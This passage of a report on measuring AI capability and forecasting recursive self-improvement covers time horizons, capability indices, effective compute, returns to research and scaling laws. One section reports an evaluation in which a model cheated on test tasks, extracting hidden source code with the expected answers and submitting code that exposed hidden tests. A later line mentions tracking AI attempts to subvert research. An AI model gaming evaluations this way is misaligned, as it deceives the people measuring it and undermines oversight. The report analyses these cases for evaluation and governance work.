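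Longer tasks are expensive to time, because several professionals would each have to spend weeks on one. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a cheaper method, which is calibrated on tasks with known human times and then estimates how long a new task would take a person from how AI systems perform on it. This could supply missing times for tasks within the range already timed. For longer tasks, the method would have to assume that the relation between human time and difficulty stays the same, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect that.

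### How the scoring of cheating changed one result

In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained code that would reveal the hidden tests.

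| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings, and only the scoring rule differs between them. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

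METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing systems, based on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-run trend.

Each rule measures something slightly different. Counting cheating as a failure suits someone who wants to know how much legitimate work the model can be trusted with, but it may understate the model's skill, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as a success overstates the model's skill at software engineering. Finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment is also a capability, though, and someone worried about computer security would want to measure it separately. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so the amount of cheating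 depends partly on the test.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an index that drops human time altogether. Like METR's method, it draws on item-response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams. Nguyen and Fithian use a version of this theory in which each AI system has an ability α, each task has a difficulty θ, and the difference between them determines the odds of success:

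log(odds of success) = α − βθ

The fit estimates the systems' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. Nobody has to decide beforehand which tasks are hard, because the hard tasks are those that only the most capable systems solve.

This makes it possible to compare systems that never took the same test. Suppose an old system and a middling one both took one benchmark, and the middling one and a new one both took a harder benchmark. The middling system's results show how much harder the second benchmark is, which places the old and new systems on one scale. METR can add a task only after finding out how long it takes a person, whereas Epoch can add any benchmark that enough systems have taken. Nguyen and Fithian regard this as the index's main advantage, and its lack of interpretability as the drawback that comes with it. A regulator can't tell from a five-point rise what the newer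 system can do that the older one couldn't.

The method also can't determine the ability of a system that solves everything, because any value above some level fits the data equally well. The index therefore needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks. It reduces all skills to a single ability value, so a system that is very good at mathematics and poor at long projects could get the same value as one with the opposite profile, although the two pose quite different risks.

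Scales of this kind have no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every α and 10/β to every θ leaves all predicted odds unchanged, so whoever publishes the index has to pick reference points. A system at 160 is therefore not twice as capable as one at 80, just as 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.

### Effective compute

Effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, has a natural zero. If a new training method reaches last year's score with a third of the computation, it is three times as efficient. A developer who adopts it and also uses ten times as much computation raises effective compute 30-fold. The unit is arbitrary, but these ratios are the same in any unit.

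Another advantage is that most of the information exists before anyone tests the system. The developer knows how much computation a planned run will use and can estimate the efficiency of its methods from smaller runs.

However, effective compute measures input, so a forecaster still needs a second relation to predict what a system will be able to do after a 30-fold increase. The efficiency figure also depends on the benchmark used to define it, since a method that saves two thirds of the computation on one benchmark may save only half on another. And some innovations have no finite value on this scale, because they make possible a task that the old method could not have done with any amount of computation.

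Ord raises the related worry that even unlimited effective compute might not produce a system good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check. On problems without a clean check, performance may level off no matter how much computation is used. Effective compute could then grow explosively while the system stayed below human level in some fields.

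### The log-loss index

Jafari and colleagues construct an index of their own for their tests. It starts from losses, which are numbers that get smaller as a system makes fewer or less serious errors on a benchmark. Each benchmark has a weight w, with the weights adding up to 1, and a floor L*, the error that no system could avoid. The index takes the weighted average of log(L/L*), reverses its sign so that improvement counts upward, and sets the result to zero at a reference date. The floors cancel in the last step, which leaves

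A(t) = Σ w · log(L_ref / L(t))

where L_ref is the loss at the reference date. A rise of 1 means that losses have fallen by a factor of e, about 2.7, on (geometric) average.

The index takes little compute, and the rules for using it are sensible. Jafari and colleagues want the prompts, test sets and definitions frozen and published. They also ask for results from two benchmark families that share no tasks, and for further analysis if those results conflict.

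The floors cause a serious problem, though, even after they cancel, because they cap the index. Suppose a single benchmark has a loss of 2.0 at the reference date and a floor of 1.0. The index is 0.29 when the loss falls to 1.5, and 0.64 when it falls to 1.05. It can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69, because the loss can't fall below its floor. With several benchmarks, the cap is the weighted average of their individual caps.

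An index with a finite ceiling can't reach infinity, whatever the AI systems do. A certificate that no runaway of that kind is under way would always be true of the index, and for that reason it would be worthless as a safety guarantee. (Jafari and colleagues also count it as a runaway if the rate of change becomes infinite at a finite level. A ceiling doesn't exclude that.)

One way to repair the index is to measure only the part of the loss above the floor. In the example, the index would then be log(1/(L − 1)), which is 3.0 at a loss of 1.05 and rises without limit as the loss approaches 1. But this version would reach infinity once a system did as well as possible on one benchmark, even though that performance might be nothing to worry about.

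### The feedback exponent on different scales

Jafari and colleagues propose tests that depend on whether the feedback exponent p is above or below 1. They claim that the exponent does not change with the benchmark weights or with "any strictly monotone rescaling of individual losses". If that were true, the choice of measure would hardly matter.

Four numbers are enough to check this. If the rate of change is proportional to A^p, then p is the logarithm of the ratio between two successive gains, divided by the logarithm of the ratio between their starting levels. In the series 1, 2, 4, 8, the gains and their starting levels are both 1, 2 and 4, so p is 1. The table repeats the calculation after some changes of scale that look harmless.

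| Scale | Values | p from gains 1 and 2 | p from gains 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Add 10 | 11, 12, 14, 18 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| Subtract 1 | 0, 1, 3, 7 | – | 0.63 |
| Base-2 logarithm | 0, 1, 2, 3 | – | 0 |

(The dashes mark cases where the starting level is zero and the formula doesn't work.) The four systems have the same order and dates in every row, but an analyst could report extreme acceleration, ordinary exponential growth or no feedback at all, depending on the row used.

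The third row applies to the log-loss index, which starts from zero at the reference date. Moving that date shifts the index by a constant, which changes p. Jafari and colleagues fix the reference date, which makes the result reproducible but gives no reason to think that their zero is the right one.

The exponent also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. A benchmark on which the index goes 1, 2, 4, 8 has an exponent of 1, and one on which it goes 1, 2, 3, 4 has an exponent of 0. With equal weights, the average goes 1, 2, 3.5, 6, which has an exponent of 0.58 over the first three points and 0.91 over the last three.

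If A grows with exponent p, adding a constant c to A changes the exponent to p(1 + c/A). The distortion becomes negligible once A is much larger than c, so adding a constant can't change whether growth eventually becomes infinite. But monitoring has to use current values of A, where the distortion can be very large.

Measuring capability on a logarithmic scale can hide runaway growth. Suppose A starts at 1 and follows the earlier curve with an exponent of 1.1, which reaches infinity after 14.9 years. On the logarithmic scale, the exponent is 0.1 × log A, which stays below 1 until A has grown about 22,000-fold, after 9.4 years. Until then, a monitor using that scale would find an exponent below the threshold for runaway growth.

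METR's data provide a real example of this ambiguity. Nguyen and Fithian calculated an ability score for each AI system from the same results and found that, after a change of zero and unit, the scores almost match the logarithms of METR's time horizons. Those horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so the feedback exponent is about 1 if capability is measured in hours and about 0 if it is measured by ability score.

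### Growth that is singular on one scale only

Ord offers a partial solution to the problem of choosing a measure. He calls two measures similar if, whenever one grows without bound, the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, because the logarithm also grows without bound, only more slowly. If one passes every finite level before a certain date, the other does so by the same date. Whether growth is singular therefore doesn't depend on which of two similar measures is used.

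The rescue doesn't extend to super-exponential growth. A quantity that grows as e^(t²) overtakes every exponential, while its logarithm, t², does not.

This defense fails completely when one measure can reach infinity and the other can't. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use for machines. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right fails once in 100 tasks on average, and at 99.9% it fails once in 1,000. If a system improves from 99% to 100% in a year, its success rate rises by one percentage point, while its average number of tasks between failures rises from 100 to infinity.

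Physicists call an infinity of this kind a coordinate singularity because it comes from the choice of coordinates and disappears under a different choice. The first mathematical description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it was an artefact.

METR's time horizon resembles the mean time between failures. Ord argues that an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark, at any length, but not infinite intelligence or even human-level intelligence in every area. Such a system might be unable to keep learning while it works, need far more examples than a person does, or lack creativity. Other systems might solve much harder problems with much less computation. He adds that a longer horizon is a gain in duration, not speed, so it is unlikely to drive generation times towards zero. He concludes that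 time horizons are probably the wrong tool for detecting singular growth.

That conclusion seems right, but the horizon is still useful for everyday purposes. A regulator who wants to know whether AI systems can already do a day's programming unaided doesn't need a measure that behaves well at infinity.

### Choosing a measure for each decision

Effective compute is the most convenient of the four measures for deciding when to test next. A developer can estimate it roughly in advance and schedule a test for each doubling. A moderate error in the efficiency estimate only makes the test earlier or later. The Epoch index is a useful check afterwards. If it jumps while effective compute has hardly changed, the developer has probably missed a source of improvement and should test more often.

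Safeguards need a measure that closely tracks the danger. If the threshold is a system that can carry out a two-day cyberattack unaided, the closest of the four measures is a time horizon, measured on similar tasks instead of general programming. The success rate should also fit the danger. An attacker who can easily retry may need to succeed only one time in five, so waiting for the 50% horizon to reach two days would trigger safeguards too late. Two working days is 16 hours, the length at which measurements with METR's current task set become unreliable. Beyond that, a developer would have to test for the dangerous capability directly.

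An exponent p above 1 on just one of the four measures does not justify slowing or stopping a training run. The log-loss index is the weakest candidate, although Jafari and colleagues designed it for this purpose. A developer could instead halt at a set level of capability, such as success on a specified set of tasks, which no change of scale can affect. For acceleration to count as well, it should appear on at least two scales that are not similar in Ord's sense, with the zero of each fixed before the data come in.

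Developers should report their raw results: the computation used, the losses, the success rate on every task, the time humans take on each task and a record of each cheating attempt. Outside analysts could then rebuild any of these measures and correct it when someone finds a fault. Developers should also report Ord's generation times, which are measured in days and so can be compared without first choosing a scale of intelligence.

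## Estimating compute, research labour and the returns to research

A causal model of AI progress needs estimates of the factors that drive capability: training compute, algorithmic efficiency, the amount of research, the returns to that research, how much of it AI systems do, and how long one round of the feedback loop takes. Outsiders can estimate some of these from public data, but developers hold most of the data.

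*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the public estimates and lists further figures that developers could feasibly publish. Tom Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR. The table gives the main values.

| Input | Public estimate | What outsiders lack |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | grows 4 to 5 times a year | figures for most models since 2024 |
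| Algorithmic efficiency | grows 1.5 to 10 times a year | the same figures, which they need to calculate it |
| Staff at leading developers | grows 2 to 3 times a year | how many of the staff are researchers |
| Stock of AI chips | grows 3.3 times a year | how much of it goes to experiments |
| Spending on AI systems that do research | none | any figure at all |
| Research gained from a more capable AI system | perhaps 9% per point on Epoch's index | a controlled experiment |

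### Computing power

Training computation has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 each year since 2010. An outsider can calculate the figure for a single model by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran and the speed they sustained, but few of these figures are public for models released since 2024. Extrapolating the old trend soon becomes inaccurate, because three years of growth produces a 64-fold increase at a factor of 4 a year and a 125-fold increase at a factor of 5.

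Training computation may not keep growing at its current rate. The world's AI computing capacity grows more slowly, by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If both rates continued, the share of that capacity needed for the largest training runs would rise by about a third every year, unless developers let the runs last longer. Money and electricity could also run short, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

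A regulator who counts only final training runs would miss most of the computing that AI companies use for research. By one estimate, OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research computing for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Researchers calculate algorithmic efficiency as a remainder because they cannot observe it directly. They measure how much performance has improved, subtract what the extra computation would have achieved by itself, and credit the rest to better algorithms. In the simplest version, they measure how much less computation the same result now takes. By 2026, matching the prediction error of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, took about 700 times less computation, which is a factor of about 2.5 a year.

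Published estimates vary widely, partly because they count different things. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of a factor of 3 a year for pre-training. Two later estimates cover the whole training process and ought to be higher, but one is 3.5 and the other is 10, so scope explains only part of the difference. The 2024 estimate is also uncertain. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives it as a doubling time of 8 months with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year.

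Some estimates measure the cost of running a model instead of training it. Forethought cites an informal analysis that estimates the cost of running a language model of fixed quality has halved every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold drop each year. Some of that drop comes from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins, so it overstates the gains from better algorithms.

The rate of algorithmic progress also depends on model size. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others that puts progress in pre-training at 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. Some improvements help only when a developer has enough computation to use them. In an extreme case, capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training computation and A is the quality of the algorithms. If A is 1,000 and T is 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling A changes nothing, while doubling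 T raises capability to 40,000. An analyst who assumes that capability is simply A × T would calculate A as 100 before T doubled and 200 after, and would report that algorithms had become twice as good when A had stayed at 1,000.

The rate of algorithmic progress affects how much a limit on computation would slow AI development. Suppose training computation grows by a factor of 4.5 a year. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, they account for about 42% of the growth in effective compute, measured in doublings. If they improve by a factor of 10, they account for about 60%. A freeze on training computation would therefore leave between two fifths and three fifths of the growth in place at first. It would leave less if algorithms depend on scale, as Gundlach suggests. However, Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have found large-scale algorithms because they were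 scaling up. Under a freeze, developers would have a reason to look for methods that work at a fixed size.

### Research effort and the returns to it

To calculate the returns to research, a forecaster needs to know how fast research effort has grown. Staff numbers are the easiest proxy, but they include people who sell products or run the office. They also leave out computing power, which AI researchers need for experiments.

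Cunningham and colleagues combine these inputs by weighting the growth of each by its share of spending. They reason that a company spending sensibly would move money from salaries to chips if a dollar of chips produced more research, and would continue until the two returns were equal. Spending shares would then reflect how much each input contributes at the margin. The weights are poorly known. One estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model, but nobody outside the companies knows what they spend on AI systems that do research.

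Forethought's measure of the returns to research, r, is the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Eth and Davidson explain it with a toy example in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of computers. At first, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. Each doubling lets the same computers run twice as many researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (r = 0.63), the next two take 6 and 18 papers. The first three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last (r = 1.71), the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. At r = 1, each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last, and growth is exponential.

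Eth and Davidson estimate r from research by humans, because r relates progress to effort regardless of who makes it. They rely mainly on analyses by Epoch AI, which compared efficiency gains in several fields with the growth of research in each.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% interval 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
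| Solvers for logical puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

They give most weight to image recognition, which resembles current AI research more than the others do. They then allow up to a factor of 2 for improvements made after the main training, and plausibly another factor of 2 for gains in what systems can do, which gives a best guess of 1 to 4. They lower this range to 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had growing computing power for experiments, which a loop on fixed hardware would lack.

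The data support the first step much better than the later ones, since both factors of 2 and the final reduction are judgements. Even the interval for image recognition extends below 1. Including growth in computing power in the measure of research effort can by itself move the estimate from above 1 to below 1. If efficiency triples every year and the only input is staff, which doubles every year, the ratio of the growth rates is log 3 / log 2, or 1.58. If the only input is chips, which grow by a factor of 3.3 a year, the ratio is 0.92.

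Progress could still be fast with r below 1. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. At r = 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still becomes about 30 times better in under a year. At r = 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. A developer would have to prepare safeguards quickly in either case, but only at r = 3 would it have almost no time to react between doublings.

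### Two different numbers called r

Forethought and Ord both use the letter r, but Ord's r is the feedback exponent, written p here. The two are easy to confuse because both have a threshold of 1. In terms of Jones's λ (for duplicated effort) and β (for ideas getting harder to find), Forethought's r equals λ/β under steady growth, while p equals 1 + λ − β on fixed hardware. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.

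| λ | β | Forethought's r | Feedback exponent p | Date of infinity if the first doubling takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 1.2 | 7.7 years |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.33 | 1.1 | 14.9 years |

The two rows have the same r, but one explosion takes almost twice as long as the other. An estimate of r can therefore show which side of the threshold the loop is on, but not how long an explosion would take. Forecasting that also requires λ, which the ratio of two growth rates doesn't provide.

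### Whether scarce computing power blocks the loop

An AI system that does research cheaply may still have to wait for computers to test its ideas. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, but when it is below 1, the scarce input limits how much research gets done. At σ = 0.5, with both inputs equally important at the start, unlimited labour could at most double the amount of research if computing power stays fixed. At σ = 0, more labour adds nothing unless computing power grows with it.

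Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate for frontier AI research of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. Their baseline model suggests that the two are strong substitutes, so a loop of AI improving AI could speed up without more chips. Their second model assumes that experiments must grow with the largest systems, and its estimate of σ is close to 0. Under that assumption, a company with four times as many chips as last year can run no more experiments than before if each one needs four times as much computing power.

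So the same data support opposite conclusions, and the choice between them depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work at full size. Forethought argues that they often can, citing OpenAI's prediction of some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs, and some research, such as work on the harness, needs little. But predicting how a known method will scale is easier than finding out whether a new one will work, so the GPT-4 result is not conclusive.

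Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers estimate how research progress depends on labour and computing power by giving research teams random amounts of each and comparing their progress. Using AI labour would be cheaper than using people. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Only developers can run these studies at the scale that matters.

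Computing power need not stay fixed, however. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model several technologies that feed into one another, such as software and chips. Suppose that 1% better software speeds up software progress by 0.6% and chip progress by 0.5%, and that 1% better chips speed up chip progress by 0.6% and software progress by 0.5%. Neither technology could sustain an acceleration alone, since 0.6 is below 1, but the two could together, because a 1% improvement in both speeds up progress in each by 1.1%. An estimate of r for software alone would leave out this effect. The feedback through chips would be slower, though, because factories take time to build.

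### How much of the research AI systems do

Reports of AI's contribution to AI research measure different things. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to company figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Anthropic staff surveyed for the release of Claude Mythos Preview put their own productivity gain at about 4 times. Technical workers in a METR survey reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. The surveys covered different people, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but the largest of the three figures comes from counting lines of code rather than estimating productivity.

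Activity can rise much more than finished work because coding is only one stage of a project. If coding took 40% of an engineer's time and became eight times as fast, and nothing else changed, the engineer would finish about 1.5 times as many projects. Even infinitely fast coding would raise this to only about 1.7 times. Self-reports can also be unreliable because people may not know how long the work would have taken without AI. In a 2025 controlled study by METR's Joel Becker and others, AI made experienced programmers slower.

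Spending on coding agents is harder to dismiss as evidence, because the company pays for it. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and about $600 in late August. These figures show heavy use, but they don't measure how much the research improved.

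The choice of tasks also matters. Anthropic reported a comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Such decisions are more central to research than the number of lines of code written, but choosing the better of two options differs from coming up with the options.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which better AI adds to research. The same computer can supply more AI labour, or AI can take over tasks that only humans could do before. If every task is needed and no task can easily replace another, the tasks left to humans soon limit the gains from extra AI labour, and only AI taking over those tasks removes the limit. Developers would therefore learn more from listing the research tasks that still need a person than from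 measuring the total amount of work that AI does.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics because no single one is reliable. Those most useful for a growth model are

- the share of research spending that goes to computing instead of people,
- how computing power is divided among training, experiments and internal use of AI,
- how researchers spend their time, recorded by software,
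- the number and seniority of researchers,
- the yearly fall in the computation needed for a fixed result.

Other metrics concern human oversight, such as how often AI systems try to subvert the research they are doing. Chan and colleagues expect companies to find headcount and spending fairly easy to track. Time records need new software and raise privacy concerns. Because some figures are commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and possibly publish only industry-wide totals.

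*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both published metrics of this kind, including productivity and the resources that AI agents use, but that neither company has proposed a value at which it would restrict automation. Chan and colleagues don't propose a clear cut-off either.

### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop by multiplying three numbers:

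strength = r × q × s

Here r is the returns to research, as in Forethought's work, and q is the gain in research effort from an AI system that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last factor, s, is the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency is multiplied by e (about 2.7).

The product is the number of further index points that one extra point eventually leads to, much like the multiplication factor in Yudkowsky's reactor. If the product is above 1, AI progress would keep speeding up even without growth in human labour or computing power, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration.

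They set r to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. They set s to 6.5, based on the relation between index scores and training computation. This assumes that better algorithms are worth as much as the computation they save, which Gundlach's findings call into question. With these values, the strength exceeds 1 if q is above about 15%.

There is hardly any direct evidence on q. The team starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not established any gain from AI in engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is right, each point added about 9%, since 1.09^16 is about 4. The strength of the loop is then 0.56, so one extra point leads to another 0.56, which leads to another 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points.

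A feedback loop of this strength would noticeably speed up AI research, as Anthropic says is happening, without causing runaway growth. The developers' statements are therefore compatible with a strength below 1.

However, the result depends heavily on the inputs. The table shows the result for other values that Cunningham and colleagues cite, with research effort still tripling every year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
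|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3 times | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Eight of the nine values are below the threshold of 1. The ninth, which combines the highest estimate of algorithmic progress with the highest productivity gain, is above it. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely too high. They also note that a productivity gain in human tasks overstates the gain in research, because research needs more than labour. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort by only 59%, or about 3% per point, and the loop's strength is then 0.19.

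A second way to estimate q also suggests a low value. If one index point makes AI labour γ per cent more effective, then q is γ multiplied by AI labour's share of research spending. Older Epoch data imply a γ of 15 to 30. Even if γ is 30, a q of 9% would require developers to have spent about 29% of their research budgets on running AI systems, and a q of 15% would require about half. Cunningham and colleagues think the share is probably still low. The estimate of γ is out of date, but spending can be audited. If a regulator could request only one new figure, it should probably be this share, because it would improve the estimate of q more than another survey of employees would.

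METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, people had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each further 1%, though that figure is very uncertain. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version. The models found some cheap improvements at first, but Cunningham and colleagues report that progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that picks only the apples within its reach. The robot saves people work, but buying more of its time doesn't get the higher apples. A more capable agent may be able to reach some of them.

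However, an average over 16 points hides any recent rise in q. If productivity only doubled over the whole period, but all the gain came with the last four points, q over those four was 19% and the strength was above 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect q to be rising.

They also leave out the revenue from better AI, which pays for more chips. With a strength of 0.56 for the research loop and two thirds of research spending going to computing, their equation for the combined loops gives a value above 1 if each index point raises a developer's computing budget by more than about 4%. Nobody has measured this percentage, and doing so would be hard because these budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. The money loop is also slower than the research loop.

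The evidence suggests that the feedback loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration on its own, but the estimate's uncertainty is larger than its distance from the threshold at which the loop could do so. In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A developer could use the estimate to decide which data to collect next, but it is too uncertain to justify dropping a safeguard.

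### Generation time

None of these estimates covers how long one round of the loop takes, and there is little public information about it. Forethought describes pre-training of the largest models as several months of continuous work by large data centres, followed by a much shorter second phase. That second phase, which includes reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), has been getting longer and more important. These descriptions are too rough for a growth model, which needs a series of measured values.

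Developers can use gains in algorithmic efficiency to shorten training runs as well as to train more capable models. Suppose a run takes 60 days and algorithms become 30 times as efficient. A developer could keep the run at 60 days and use the whole gain for capability, or cut it to 20 days and use the remaining factor of 10 for capability. Eth and Davidson expect developers to favour shorter runs if progress speeds up, because a model that takes months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished.

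Shorter training runs would shorten the whole round by a smaller proportion, because designing and testing the model would still take time. Suppose design and testing take 30 days in every round, while training takes 60 days in the first round and a third as long in each round as in the one before. The first four rounds then last about 90, 50, 37 and 32 days, and every later round still takes more than 30. A regulator would need to know how long each stage takes, as well as the total, to judge how far the loop could speed up.

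Ord proposes that developers be required to report their generation times. Such a rule would need a precise definition of generation time, since he notes that some feedback loops have no clear generations. For example, a developer might update a model every week without giving it a new name. One workable definition would be the time from when a system starts helping with research to when a successor it helped build takes over that work.

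Release dates would be a poor substitute for dates of internal use because developers use new systems internally first. OpenAI's chart shows a jump in spending per researcher in late July, and Willison's best guess is that employees had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, a round of the loop had ended weeks before the model was released. A developer could easily report the dates of internal use, and they would reveal much less about its methods than figures for training computation or spending.

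## Predicting a capability before the system exists

To predict what a planned system will be able to do, a developer has to estimate training loss from the planned computation, benchmark scores from the loss, and what the system will do in use from the scores. Each estimate is harder to make than the one before, and errors in one carry over to the next.

### From computation to training loss

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its training loss measures how far off the predictions are. A scaling law is an equation, fitted to finished training runs, that gives the loss for a given amount of computation. An influential early one, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), has the form

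L = (C₀/C)^0.054

where C is the training computation and C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much computation therefore lowers the loss by about 12%. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the studies that fit this form, and nearly all of them found an exponent of about 0.05.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company used a scaling law to forecast GPT-4's final loss. The company trained smaller models by the same method, with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and fitted their losses with L = aC^(−b) + c, where L is loss and C is training computation. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any results from that run. The final loss, measured on company code that was not in the training data, was very close to the prediction.

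The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, and leaving it out can make a long extrapolation badly wrong. Suppose the true relation is L = C^(−0.1) + 1, and a developer has three runs at C = 1, 10 and 100, with losses of 2.00, 1.79 and 1.63. A pure power law through the first and last points misses the middle one by less than 1%. At C = 1,000,000, 10,000 times the largest run, it predicts a loss of 1.08, but the true loss is 1.25. Even slight noise in the three runs would make it impossible to tell which formula was right.

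*Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that the fitted law depends on the range of computation and on which training runs go into the fit. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* predicts that its own equations will fail far beyond the sizes it tested, because the equation for computation eventually contradicts the equation for data. The point where this happens is very sensitive to the exact exponents.

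A scaling-law prediction also depends on the large run using the same method as the small ones. A developer who changes the method can train a new set of small models, which takes little computation compared with the main run. Outsiders can't do this for a closed system, and they often don't know how much computation its training used. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) assembles a public record of 62 selected AI systems. Of the 27 closed ones, 19 have no estimate of training computation, including every closed release from 2026. All 35 systems with downloadable weights have an estimate, but none has a METR time horizon. That leaves seven systems for relating computation to time horizon, none of them from 2026.

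### From loss to a benchmark score

Loss is an average over a very large number of predictions, most of which have little to do with any particular skill. Models with lower loss usually score higher on benchmarks, but the relation varies by task.

OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation and the formula

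average of −log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem. The company registered its predictions before training finished. They were accurate for most groups of problems, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and the formula works only for problems that every small model solves at least once in a large number of attempts. Forecasts for safety often concern the opposite kind of problem, one that no small model can solve at all.

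Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict from training compute. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced this to the way the tests are scored. A model assigns a probability to every continuation of the question, but its score depends only on whether the correct option gets more probability than the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option 4% and the strongest wrong option 3%, while a larger model gives them 8% and 9%. The correct option has become twice as likely, but the larger model gets the question wrong.

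The team measured this effect in five families of models on 12 benchmarks. On a set of grade-school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer correlated strongly (above 0.75) with computation for about 90% of the questions. This share fell to about 40% when the calculation included the wrong options, and it fell further when answers were scored only as right or wrong. A developer forecasting the score would therefore also have to forecast which wrong answers become more probable as models grow.

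Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often a simple relation between loss and score holds. They found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 tasks, or 39%. As models improved, scores on the other 28 fell, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend, or were too noisy to extrapolate.

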